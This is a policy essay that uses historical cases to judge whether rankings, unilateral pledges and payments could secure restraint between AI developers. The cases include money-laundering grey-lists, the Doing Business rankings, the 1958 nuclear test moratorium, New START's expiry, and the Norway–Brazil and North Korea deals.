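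The evidence that banks penalised listed countries is more contested. Morse estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 14 per cent. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this explanation. They later showed that missing data had cut Morse's sample to ten countries. Restoring the missing countries reduced the estimated fall to under 3 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A stricter method gave a range from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, too wide to show whether listing reduced lending.

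They also found that banks might ignore the lists because banks consult dozens or even hundreds of others and buy detailed data on individual clients. Governments may therefore be reforming to avoid a punishment that banks rarely impose.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used quarterly data on 86 countries, 45 of which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had grey-listed, to test whether capital flows changed suddenly when the FATF published its decision. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, mainly in developing and more open economies, and countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list. The paper also reviews earlier data in which listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. The finer timing of the quarterly data makes it likely that listing causes economic harm in some countries,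 though *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found the harm mainly between 2008 and 2015, with some positive correlations later.

Even when being on a money-laundering list has a real cost, governments have mostly responded by passing laws to get off it, which is much easier than changing what their banks do. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with the standard on making money laundering a crime, but that banks often fail to screen their customers. Estimates collected by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) suggest that authorities intercept 0.1 to 1.1 per cent of illicit funds, although that figure leaves out any crime the rules deter.

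Powerful countries can also stay off lists. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* points out that the task force has never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, although all four are among the largest suppliers of financial secrecy. Lawfare recounts that in 2019 the European Commission drew up a similar list that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, and the EU's member governments rejected it.

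### A ranking that governments chased

The World Bank's Doing Business report scored how quickly and cheaply a company could deal with regulations, for example when registering or getting a building permit. The Bank published its first data in 2002 and began to rank every country in 2006. Presidents and ministers publicly set targets for their countries' rankings. Vladimir Putin, for example, wanted Russia to rise from 120th to 20th by 2018.

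Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether reform sped up after 2006, when the World Bank began ranking all countries. They compared the cost, time, procedures and capital needed to start a business in 134 countries before and after. After allowing for the existing downward trend, they found a break in only two of the four measures: about 2 per cent fewer procedures and 5 per cent lower costs in a given year. Both results are on the edge of statistical significance. The Bank had already published ratings for several years before 2006, so the test may understate the effect.

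Doshi and his co-authors tested experimentally whether a country's ranking affects investors' recommendations. They gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed country, based on India. Some also learned that it ranked 30th, others that it ranked 130th, and a control group got no rank. On a seven-point scale, willingness to recommend investing was 1.13 points higher at rank 30 than at rank 130. It was also 0.98 points lower at rank 130 than with no rank, though controlling for the investors' backgrounds shrinks this gap to 0.59 and makes it less certain. Rank 30 had no clear advantage over no rank. Bad ratings seem to have deterred investors more than good ratings attracted them, which gives an actor that expects a bad rating a reason to avoid being rated.

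More than 50 countries also had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. These countries gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the rest. That might reflect competence, but they might also have chosen the reforms that would raise their scores most. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison of the index with surveys of firms, which found that the formal rules in the index were largely unrelated to what businesses experienced.

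The Doing Business ranking had become important enough for governments to lobby the Bank over it, and some of those governments were also the Bank's shareholders. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, said that it had manipulated the ranking against Chile's socialist government, and then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, thought such a conspiracy unlikely but didn't find the numbers any more credible as a result. Investigators later found that staff had altered data under pressure. Changes to China's data kept it at 78th in the 2018 report, instead of 85th, while the Bank's leaders were seeking its support for more capital. The Bank closed Doing Business in September 2021.

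### Shaming governments

Since 2001 the US State Department has published a report that places countries in tiers according to their efforts against human trafficking. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, found that countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once they appeared in the report, and also if they were on its "watch list". Governments in the lowest tier can lose American aid, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of publicity. It also again measures changes in law, not in trafficking itself. Politics has affected these ratings too. Reuters reported in 2015 that American diplomats had overruled the department's trafficking experts on the ratings of 14 countries.

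Campaigners who criticise human rights abuses usually have no aid to withhold. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 and counted criticism by the United Nations, the news media and Amnesty International. After criticism, governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings, torture and disappearances, which sometimes increased. Some governments couldn't control their police and soldiers, while others used violence to offset the political freedoms they had just granted. An AI developer could similarly test its public models more thoroughly while taking greater risks with models it uses only internally.

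Statistics on abuse are hard to interpret because critics look hardest where they already expect trouble. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors have also become stricter. They find more abuses and classify more acts as abuse, so the same conduct now gets a worse score. When he corrected for this, joining the UN Convention against Torture was associated with less repression rather than more. Stricter monitoring could also explain some of the harmful effects in Hoffman's review of treaties. Similarly, a developer that searches carefully for accidents and publishes them will look more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

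### Pollution figures and oil money

The US Toxics Release Inventory comes closest to showing every step from disclosure to investors' reaction to lower reported emissions. A 1986 law made factories report how much of certain chemicals they released, but did not limit the amount. When the government published the first figures in 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, according to James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995). Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later reduced their reported emissions more than their competitors did.

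Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. However, companies reported their own figures, and other pollution rules tightened over the same period. A factory that used less than a set amount of a chemical didn't have to report it. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could be due to factories dropping below this threshold. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared company reports with data from government air monitors and found that the data didn't always confirm the large reductions companies reported. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the reported decline.

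Under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, launched in the early 2000s, oil, gas and mining companies publish what they pay to governments, and governments publish what they receive. An independent administrator compares the figures, which makes it harder for officials to pocket the difference. But in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (2016), Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues examined the first 16 countries to comply and found that most measures of governance and development were no better than before, and that these countries did not outperform others.

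As with treaties, it is hard to separate the initiative's effect from differences in who joined, since both reformers and corrupt governments hoping to impress lenders had reasons to sign up. The simplest explanation for its disappointing record is that people who read the disclosures lack the power to act on them. A villager who learns that a mine paid the treasury $40 million can't make the treasury spend it on a school. Governments that dislike scrutiny can also leave, as Azerbaijan did in 2017 after the initiative suspended it.

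### Who could play the bank's part for AI?

The more successful schemes had a measure that outsiders could compare, readers who could penalize poor performance, and repeated publication, so that an actor could recover its standing by improving. AI developers publish comparable scores for capability, but safety has no measure equivalent to pounds of toxic chemicals. Researchers score companies on transparency, and some laws require disclosure, but a company can disclose its practices and still be reckless. A ranking based on a fixed set of safety tests would tempt developers to train their models to pass those tests. Publication would also have to be fast, because a developer would release many generations of models in the five years that a country could spend on the grey list before passing a law.

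Investors will punish poor safety only when they expect it to cost the company money. They moved against polluters within a day because heavy pollution meant future fines and clean-up bills. But a developer that cuts testing to release a model first may become more valuable, at least until something goes wrong, and in a race many investors will expect it to.

Insurers have a better reason to read safety reports because they pay for the damage. They can price common losses such as leaked data with some confidence, but they have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price, and the worst catastrophes would cost more than any insurer could pay. Insurers can also refuse the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from the policies they sell to companies. A rich developer can go without insurance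 unless the law requires it.

Large customers can often switch to another developer's model, which gives them more leverage than the public has. They will use it to press developers about faults that hurt them, such as unreliable answers or stolen records. The danger from an unreleased model falls on everybody, so customers will be tempted to let others pay more for a safer supplier. Governments can take harm to the public into account when they buy, and could refuse contracts to developers that don't allow outside testing. But a defence ministry that fears a rival may want the most capable model, whatever its safety rating.

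Cloud providers most resemble the banks, because a developer that loses access to its compute can't train its next model and has only a few other suppliers to turn to. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers that rent their computers, and Google trains its own models in its own data centres. They have little reason to turn away a developer because of its bad safety rating.

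Like cloud providers, banks had little reason to turn away business until regulators began to fine them. Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions failures. A government could similarly require cloud providers to check poorly rated developers more closely, and penalise providers that didn't. This would require a national law but no treaty. It would work best on developers that rent their compute, while companies with their own data centres would need direct regulation.

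Such a law would have much less effect between rival powers. Grey-listing hurts countries that need foreign banks, and the inflows fell most in developing economies. The United States and China have their own investors, cloud providers and government buyers, so a bad rating from abroad would do little harm to their leading developers unless their own government enforced it.

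## Historical cases of restraint without a treaty

Poor ratings from abroad have little influence on great powers, but great powers have sometimes restrained themselves with no treaty in force. Usually one side announced a step and waited to see whether the other would match it, an approach known as reciprocal unilateral measures. It has worked best for weapons that neither side much wanted.

### Giving up weapons of little use

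On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States promised to destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, and it had done so by 1973. It gave up little, because officials thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. They also feared that a cheap way of killing large numbers of people would mainly help weaker states.

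Nixon asked for nothing in return. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined, but the convention did not provide for inspections. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases such as smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia "did not comply fully" with the convention, which understates the violation.

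Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Soviet officials doubted the Americans had really ended their biological weapons program. Moscow would have had trouble telling a sincere renunciation from a fake one, because a germ-weapons laboratory resembles a vaccine plant. Nixon's renunciation therefore failed Kydd's test of reassurance, since a state that planned to cheat could have made the same announcement. But giving up the weapons left the United States no worse defended, which is probably why the American promise has lasted.

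The American nuclear withdrawals of 1991 drew a much better response. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) off its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

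These weapons had lost most of their purpose. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and many of the American shells in Germany would have landed on German soil. A failed coup in Moscow in August had also raised the prospect that the Soviet state would collapse with warheads scattered across its republics. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that leaders have to feel the consequences of having no agreement before they will negotiate seriously, as they did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The coup seems to have had that effect. American money later helped Russia dismantle weapons, so some of this restraint was paid for.

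Neither side agreed to inspections, and they now dispute what happened. The US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States had "earnestly abided by its commitments" while Russia had disregarded its own. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, claimed that Russia had expanded its shorter-range systems instead of removing or destroying them. This is hard to reconcile with outside estimates, which put the Soviet stock of tactical warheads at well over ten thousand in 1991 and Russia's at one to two thousand today. A narrower and more convincing complaint is that Russia never showed that it had finished the promised cuts, and that it later modernised what it had kept. Russia would have retired some of the warheads anyway because they were old and it lacked money.

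In April 2022, the United States made another promise that required it to give up little, pledging not to test missiles that destroy satellites by hitting them. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and the pledge allowed it to keep its missiles and to jam or blind satellites. More than 35 countries followed, and 155 voted for a UN resolution in favour of such pledges that December. China, Russia and India, the only other countries that had carried out such tests, made no pledge.

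Anyone with a good radar can see a breach of this pledge. Russia's test in November 2021 left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. Debris also threatens the tester's own satellites, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint since then comes from the pledges. The pledges may also have shifted competition to weapons they don't cover. DiNanno says Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites from orbit.

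### Pausing a real arms race

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 required a much larger sacrifice. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were designing lighter and more powerful warheads, and relied on tests to do it. The first attempt at a pause failed. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, just after finishing a series of tests and just before the Americans were due to begin one. The Americans went ahead with their tests, and the Soviets resumed theirs in the autumn.

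President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open, if the Soviet Union did the same. Soviet scientists exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, but Eisenhower kept to his offer. For the next 34 months, none of the three powers is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon.

Each side could detect a large explosion in the air from its fallout and pressure waves, but small underground tests were harder to detect. American scientists showed in 1959 that a tester might muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. The moratorium also had no agreed definition of a test. American laboratories secretly ran experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, and officials decided that these didn't count as tests.

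Eisenhower let the formal promise lapse at the end of 1959 but said he would give notice before testing again. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union later used the French tests to justify its own. In the summer of 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare for new tests. He announced the decision on 30 August, and the first test followed two days later. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made.

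Foreign governments detected these explosions but had not seen the preparations in time to respond. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a full atmospheric series. Fudenberg and Koh found the same weakness in their model of secret progress. An AI developer could likewise spend a pause gathering data and chips and improving its methods, then start its next training run with a lead.

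The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, where the parties couldn't agree on inspections. The United States stopped underground tests too in 1992, and the major powers have since relied on national moratoria because the treaty banning all tests has never taken effect. That pause has lasted far longer, partly because the established powers already had designs that worked. The pause is now in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and Putin asked his officials for proposals on resuming Russia's, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. DiNanno has accused Russia of small forbidden tests and China of hiding one on 22 June 2020 by decoupling, which muffles the seismic signal. His speech included no evidence that outsiders could use to check the claim about China.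 Rivals can avoid such disputes only if they can detect even the smallest breach of what they promised.

### A promise with sanctions behind it

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to benefit its own companies. The agreement still allowed spying for national security. China was giving up more than the United States, because its companies had more catching up to do and stolen designs were a cheap way to do it.

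China had a reason to agree. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014. In April 2015 Obama authorized his officials to sanction anyone who profited from theft by hacking, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that they might do so before Xi's visit to Washington.

The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption at the time, and either could have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so better concealment would have looked like restraint. Another company, CrowdStrike, said it had seen attempted break-ins at American firms within weeks of the announcement.

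By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. That December prosecutors charged two more hackers over a campaign that they said had continued into that year. The United States had by then begun a trade war with China, which may have weakened the bargain, since keeping its promise no longer spared China from penalties. If the fall in hacking was real, the threat led to perhaps two years of restraint.

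### Scientists who stopped their own work

Companies and laboratories also race each other, and biologists once agreed to pause some experiments without any law requiring it. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria.

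The deferral lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Nobody is known to have broken the deferral. The field was small, its members knew one another, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. Stanley Cohen, who had made one of the few suitable carriers for foreign genes, also asked scientists who requested it to promise not to use it for the riskiest work.

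Scientists gave up little, since they lost months rather than years, could continue most of their research, and expected rules that would let them resume the rest. A race for a valuable product put more strain on the arrangement. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing to clone the gene for insulin and used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Nicholas Wade revealed the breach in *Science* that September. The team had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but had kept quiet about the first attempt.

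The scientists' promise also did not restrain the Soviet military, which was setting up Biopreparat at about the same time, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons. A moratorium can fail to cover the most dangerous work even if everyone who announces it complies.

### Warhead limits after New START

The expiry of New START on 5 February 2026 began a test of whether the United States and Russia would restrain their nuclear forces without a treaty. The treaty had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. American officials thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead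 limit for parts of 2024, but Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes their "high confidence" that it had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. Officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, which the Kremlin confirmed but Washington did not.

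Russia's position changed within a week. The day before the treaty expired, the foreign ministry said both sides were free to choose their next steps. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Russia Will Stick to Nuclear Weapons Limits* (2026) calls this backtracking. Lavrov added that he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to exceed the limits.

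The United States made no matching promise. DiNanno described the expiry as "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", although the limits had bound both countries. He said that the president could order the use of warheads held in reserve. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reports that on 3 March the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead. Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* reports that the Air Force has said it is ready to add warheads to these missiles if ordered. Each of the 400 missiles carries a single warhead, so adding one to each would put 400 more into service.

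Moscow's complaints have grown, although preparing to add warheads isn't the same as adding them. In July the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Washington had chosen an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). By August Washington had declined to discuss keeping them, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) also reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

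These statements don't establish whether either country is still below 1,550 warheads. Höller (2026) points out in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* that both now depend on their own intelligence. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, which New START's inspectors used to check. Either side could therefore exceed the limit for some time before the other was sure of it.

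Both sides still have a reason to wait. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading warheads if the United States began to expand its forces. Experts cited in Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* think each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. The situation would resemble a stag hunt if not for China. DiNanno expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and calls limits with Russia alone irresponsible. France played a much smaller part in ending the test moratorium, but the difficulty is similar because two rivals may be willing to accept mutual restraint and still refuse it because of a third. An AI understanding between Washington and Beijing might avoid this problem as long as nobody else is close to the frontier.

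### Why some promises lasted

The cases differ in how much restraint cost, whether rivals could see a breach, and what a cheat had to fear.

| Case | Cost of holding back | Could rivals see a breach? | Threatened penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High | Yes, except small tests | Renewed testing | Held for 34 months |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Low for the US | Barely | None | US kept its promise; Soviet programme grew |
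| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low | In part | None | Large cuts; compliance disputed |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | High for China | In part, often late | Sanctions | Apparent fall, then return |
| Anti-satellite tests, from 2022 | Low | Yes, at once | None | China, Russia and India made no pledge |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Modest | Mostly, through publication | Loss of standing | Held until rules replaced it |
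| Warhead limits, 2026 | Moderate | Missiles yes, warheads no | Matching increases | Undecided |

Low military value explains more of this restraint than any other factor. The American promises on germ weapons and anti-satellite tests, and the withdrawals of 1991, all concerned things that their owners could do without. This judgement partly reflects hindsight, because people tend to call a weapon useless once they have given it up. Soviet generals evidently didn't think germ weapons were useless, although American generals did. A weapon's value also depends on what else a country has. Nixon had nuclear weapons as a substitute for germ weapons, but a leading AI developer has no such substitute for its next model.

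Visibility made some promises easier to trust, but it didn't save the nuclear test moratorium. According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin thought in 1961 that a country's own monitoring was good enough if it could deter or reveal militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm. Monitoring for satellite tests easily meets that standard. The Soviet tests in 1961 were easy to see, but the preparations had already given Moscow a head start.

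The only evidence for sanctions is the hacking case, and its timing weakens that evidence. The case still suggests that a threat can get a country to give up something it wants, as long as the threat remains conditional.

Habits formed under an earlier treaty may also help. The superpowers kept to the main limits of their first strategic arms agreement after it expired in 1977. They then largely observed SALT II, which the US Senate never approved, until the Reagan administration abandoned it in 1986. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that Soviet violations of SALT II didn't cause its collapse. A treaty leaves behind limits that both sides know how to measure, and forces built to fit them. Russia's conduct between 2023 and 2026 fits this explanation. But the test moratorium and the 1991 withdrawals had no earlier limits to build on, so such habits can't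 be essential. AI has no earlier treaty limits either, so governments would first have to agree on what to count.

Perkovich adds that habits of restraint weaken when the balance shifts against one party, because that party becomes interested in cheating or leaving. He observes that Russia has tended to cheat and the United States to withdraw. A limit on AI would face this problem within months, because a new training method could change who benefits from the limit.

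Only three cases involved a temptation at all comparable to the one AI presents: nuclear testing, the Soviet germ programme and China's commercial hacking. The nuclear test moratorium ended in the largest burst of testing the world had seen, the Soviet Union built a vast secret germ programme, and experts still argue about the reduction in China's hacking. The moratorium is the most encouraging of the three, because both sides went almost three years without tests they badly wanted, and that would be a very long pause in AI. But in 1958 each superpower could already devastate the other, and neither expected to lose everything by falling a little behind. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would be under more pressure than Eisenhower was.

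### The cases nobody remembers

Seven cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations, particularly since the promises that required the least sacrifice were often made by the country with the least to fear. The cases are also a poor sample, because historians and campaigners are much more likely to remember restraint that a rival matched, or that went spectacularly wrong, than an offer the other side ignored. People who cite 1991 as proof that a rival will reciprocate a bold first step seldom mention the Soviet pause in nuclear testing that began in August 1985. Gorbachev invited the United States to join and extended the pause several times, but the Americans carried on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

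The bias can also run the other way, because two rivals that each quietly decide against a weapon leave no announcement to study. A fairer test would list every public offer of restraint between two rivals over several decades, including those that got no answer, and record the value of each offer as judged before its outcome was known. Without such a list, the success rate among famous cases cannot be used to estimate the chance that China would match an American pause in AI, or that the United States would match a Chinese one.

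## Historical and current cases of payment for restraint

In 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law that let the US Defense Department spend up to $400 million a year on securing and destroying the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. By the time Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy over 900 intercontinental missiles and about 30 submarines. Russia received little of the money as cash. The department mostly hired contractors and bought equipment, and its staff visited the sites to check how Russia used the equipment.

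Russia had already agreed to scrap many of these weapons but couldn't afford to do it safely, so the money did more for speed and security than for restraint. Advance spending also sometimes went wrong. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of a toxic missile fuel, relying on Russia's good faith to supply the fuel, and learned in 2002 that Russia had used it in its space programme. Critics in Congress complained, with some justice, that paying for Russia's dismantling freed Russian money for new missiles.

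A separate deal paid Russia for each delivery. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, once Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel. The American buyer, USEC, resold the fuel to power companies, which for years used it to produce about a tenth of US electricity. American monitors visited the Russian plants and installed instruments to measure the uranium as workers blended it. Deliveries stalled in the late 1990s over a price dispute, which Congress provided $325 million to help settle. The last shipment arrived on schedule in December 2013, by which time Russia had earned about $17 billion.

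The uranium deal is the clearest success among these cases. The buyer received something useful, both sides could measure it, and Russia would have lost its next payment if it had stopped delivering. But Russia kept more than enough bomb uranium for its remaining arsenal, so it was selling a surplus.

### North Korea's frozen reactors

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a nuclear programme it wanted to keep. The freeze covered a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and a plant that could extract plutonium for bombs. In return, an American-led consortium promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

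Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress weeks after the United States signed it, and the oil often arrived late. The United States spent about $400 million on oil, while South Korea and Japan paid most of the roughly $1.5 billion spent on the reactors. Builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. By then North Korea had been secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it that October, the consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

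The freeze kept the plutonium plant idle for eight years, and North Korea never finished the larger reactors. Those were valuable results for the price. The payers held back most of their payment until the end, but North Korea kept the means to resume. About 8,000 used fuel rods stayed at Yongbyon, in sealed containers that inspectors could watch but not remove, and North Korea could quickly extract their plutonium when the deal collapsed.

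### Libya and Ukraine after disarmament

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and longer-range missiles. American and British teams helped remove the equipment Libya would have needed to resume its nuclear programme, and international inspectors checked the work. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In 2011 a revolt broke out, NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him. North Korea's government said at the time that persuading Libya to disarm had been a trick to prepare for the attack.

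Libya was far from building a nuclear bomb when it gave up its program, and might not have had one by 2011 even if it had kept trying. The United States also gave Gaddafi what it had offered, which never included protection from his own people. But governments deciding whether to disarm will still consider that he was overthrown and killed after he did.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine had sent them all to Russia by June 1996 in return for reactor fuel, relief on gas debts, American money for dismantling weapons, and security promises. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. American officials chose the word "assurances" over "guarantees" because they didn't want to be obliged to fight for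 Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Ukraine received the fuel and money, but when Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, Ukraine could not get back the nuclear weapons it had given up. A country that takes an irreversible step in return for future protection must act before it receives that protection, so it needs either a protector with its own reasons to keep the promise or a form of restraint that it can reverse.

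### Forests in Brazil and oil in Ecuador

Norway offered Brazil up to $1 billion in 2008 for reducing deforestation in the Amazon. It later extended the offer and had paid about $1.2 billion by 2019, more than 90 per cent of all donations to Brazil's Amazon Fund. Brazil's space agency measured forest loss each year from satellite images, and the fund compared each year's loss with the average of an earlier ten-year period. The fund counted 100 tonnes of carbon for each hectare saved and valued the avoided carbon dioxide emissions at $5 a tonne.

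In 2012 the Amazon lost 4,571 square kilometres of forest, against a baseline of 16,531. At the Amazon Fund's rates, the difference was worth about $2.2 billion, far more than donors were willing to pay. The baseline included several years of exceptionally heavy clearing, so Brazil could have doubled its deforestation in 2012 and still qualified for money.

Norway's payments probably did not cause much of the decline. Annual deforestation had more than halved between 2004 and 2008, before the fund paid for anything, as Brazil enforced its forest laws more strictly and soy traders stopped buying from newly cleared land. The money went to environmental projects, so it did little to change ranchers' incentives. When President Jair Bolsonaro's government abolished the fund's governing committees in 2019, Norway suspended its payments, but clearing continued to rise and peaked in 2021 at about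 13,000 square kilometres. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund in 2023 and clearing fell again, but Brazil's elections seem to have affected deforestation more than Norway's payments did.

Ecuador asked for payment before there was any result to measure. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park if other countries contributed $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what he expected the oil to earn. The United Nations Development Programme ran a trust fund for the contributions. When Correa abandoned the plan in August 2013, the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the sum he sought.

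Every country would benefit from lower emissions whether or not it contributed, so each could leave others to pay. Germany's parliament had supported the idea in 2008, but a development minister appointed after the next election refused to pay into the fund. Donors also had reason to doubt Ecuador's offer not to drill, because any later president could start drilling. Ecuador promised refunds if that happened, but donors would have had to collect them from a government that needed the oil money. Drilling began in 2016. In 2023 Ecuadorians voted to stop it, and the government has been slow to comply.

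### When to pay

Payment on measured results protected the payer's money better than payment in advance. Norway could stop paying within weeks of a change in Brazilian policy, and USEC paid only for uranium it received, whereas the missile-fuel plant, funded in advance, had nothing to process when the fuel disappeared. But the arrangements that best protected the money did not necessarily produce the most restraint. Norway probably paid for a lot of forest that Brazil would have saved anyway, while advance funding let Russia dismantle weapons it couldn't otherwise have afforded to destroy.

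The uranium deal also covered a measurable step that was hard to reverse, which most AI bargains lack. Once Russia had diluted a tonne of uranium, it couldn't use that tonne in a bomb without enriching it again. A developer that skips a training run in March can start it in April, just as an oil company can return to a field it has left alone. Regular payments for continued restraint would therefore suit AI better than one large payment. Buying chips for destruction would come closest to the uranium deal.

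The baseline would be even harder to agree on than in Brazil, because a developer can announce an enormous training run and then demand payment for cancelling it. A deal between governments would also have to last through American elections, because the party that signed it might not control the money two years later.

### What could buy restraint in AI

A government or company could offer several kinds of benefits in exchange for restraint. The important differences are whether the provider can stop the benefit after a breach and whether the benefit helps the recipient build more powerful AI.

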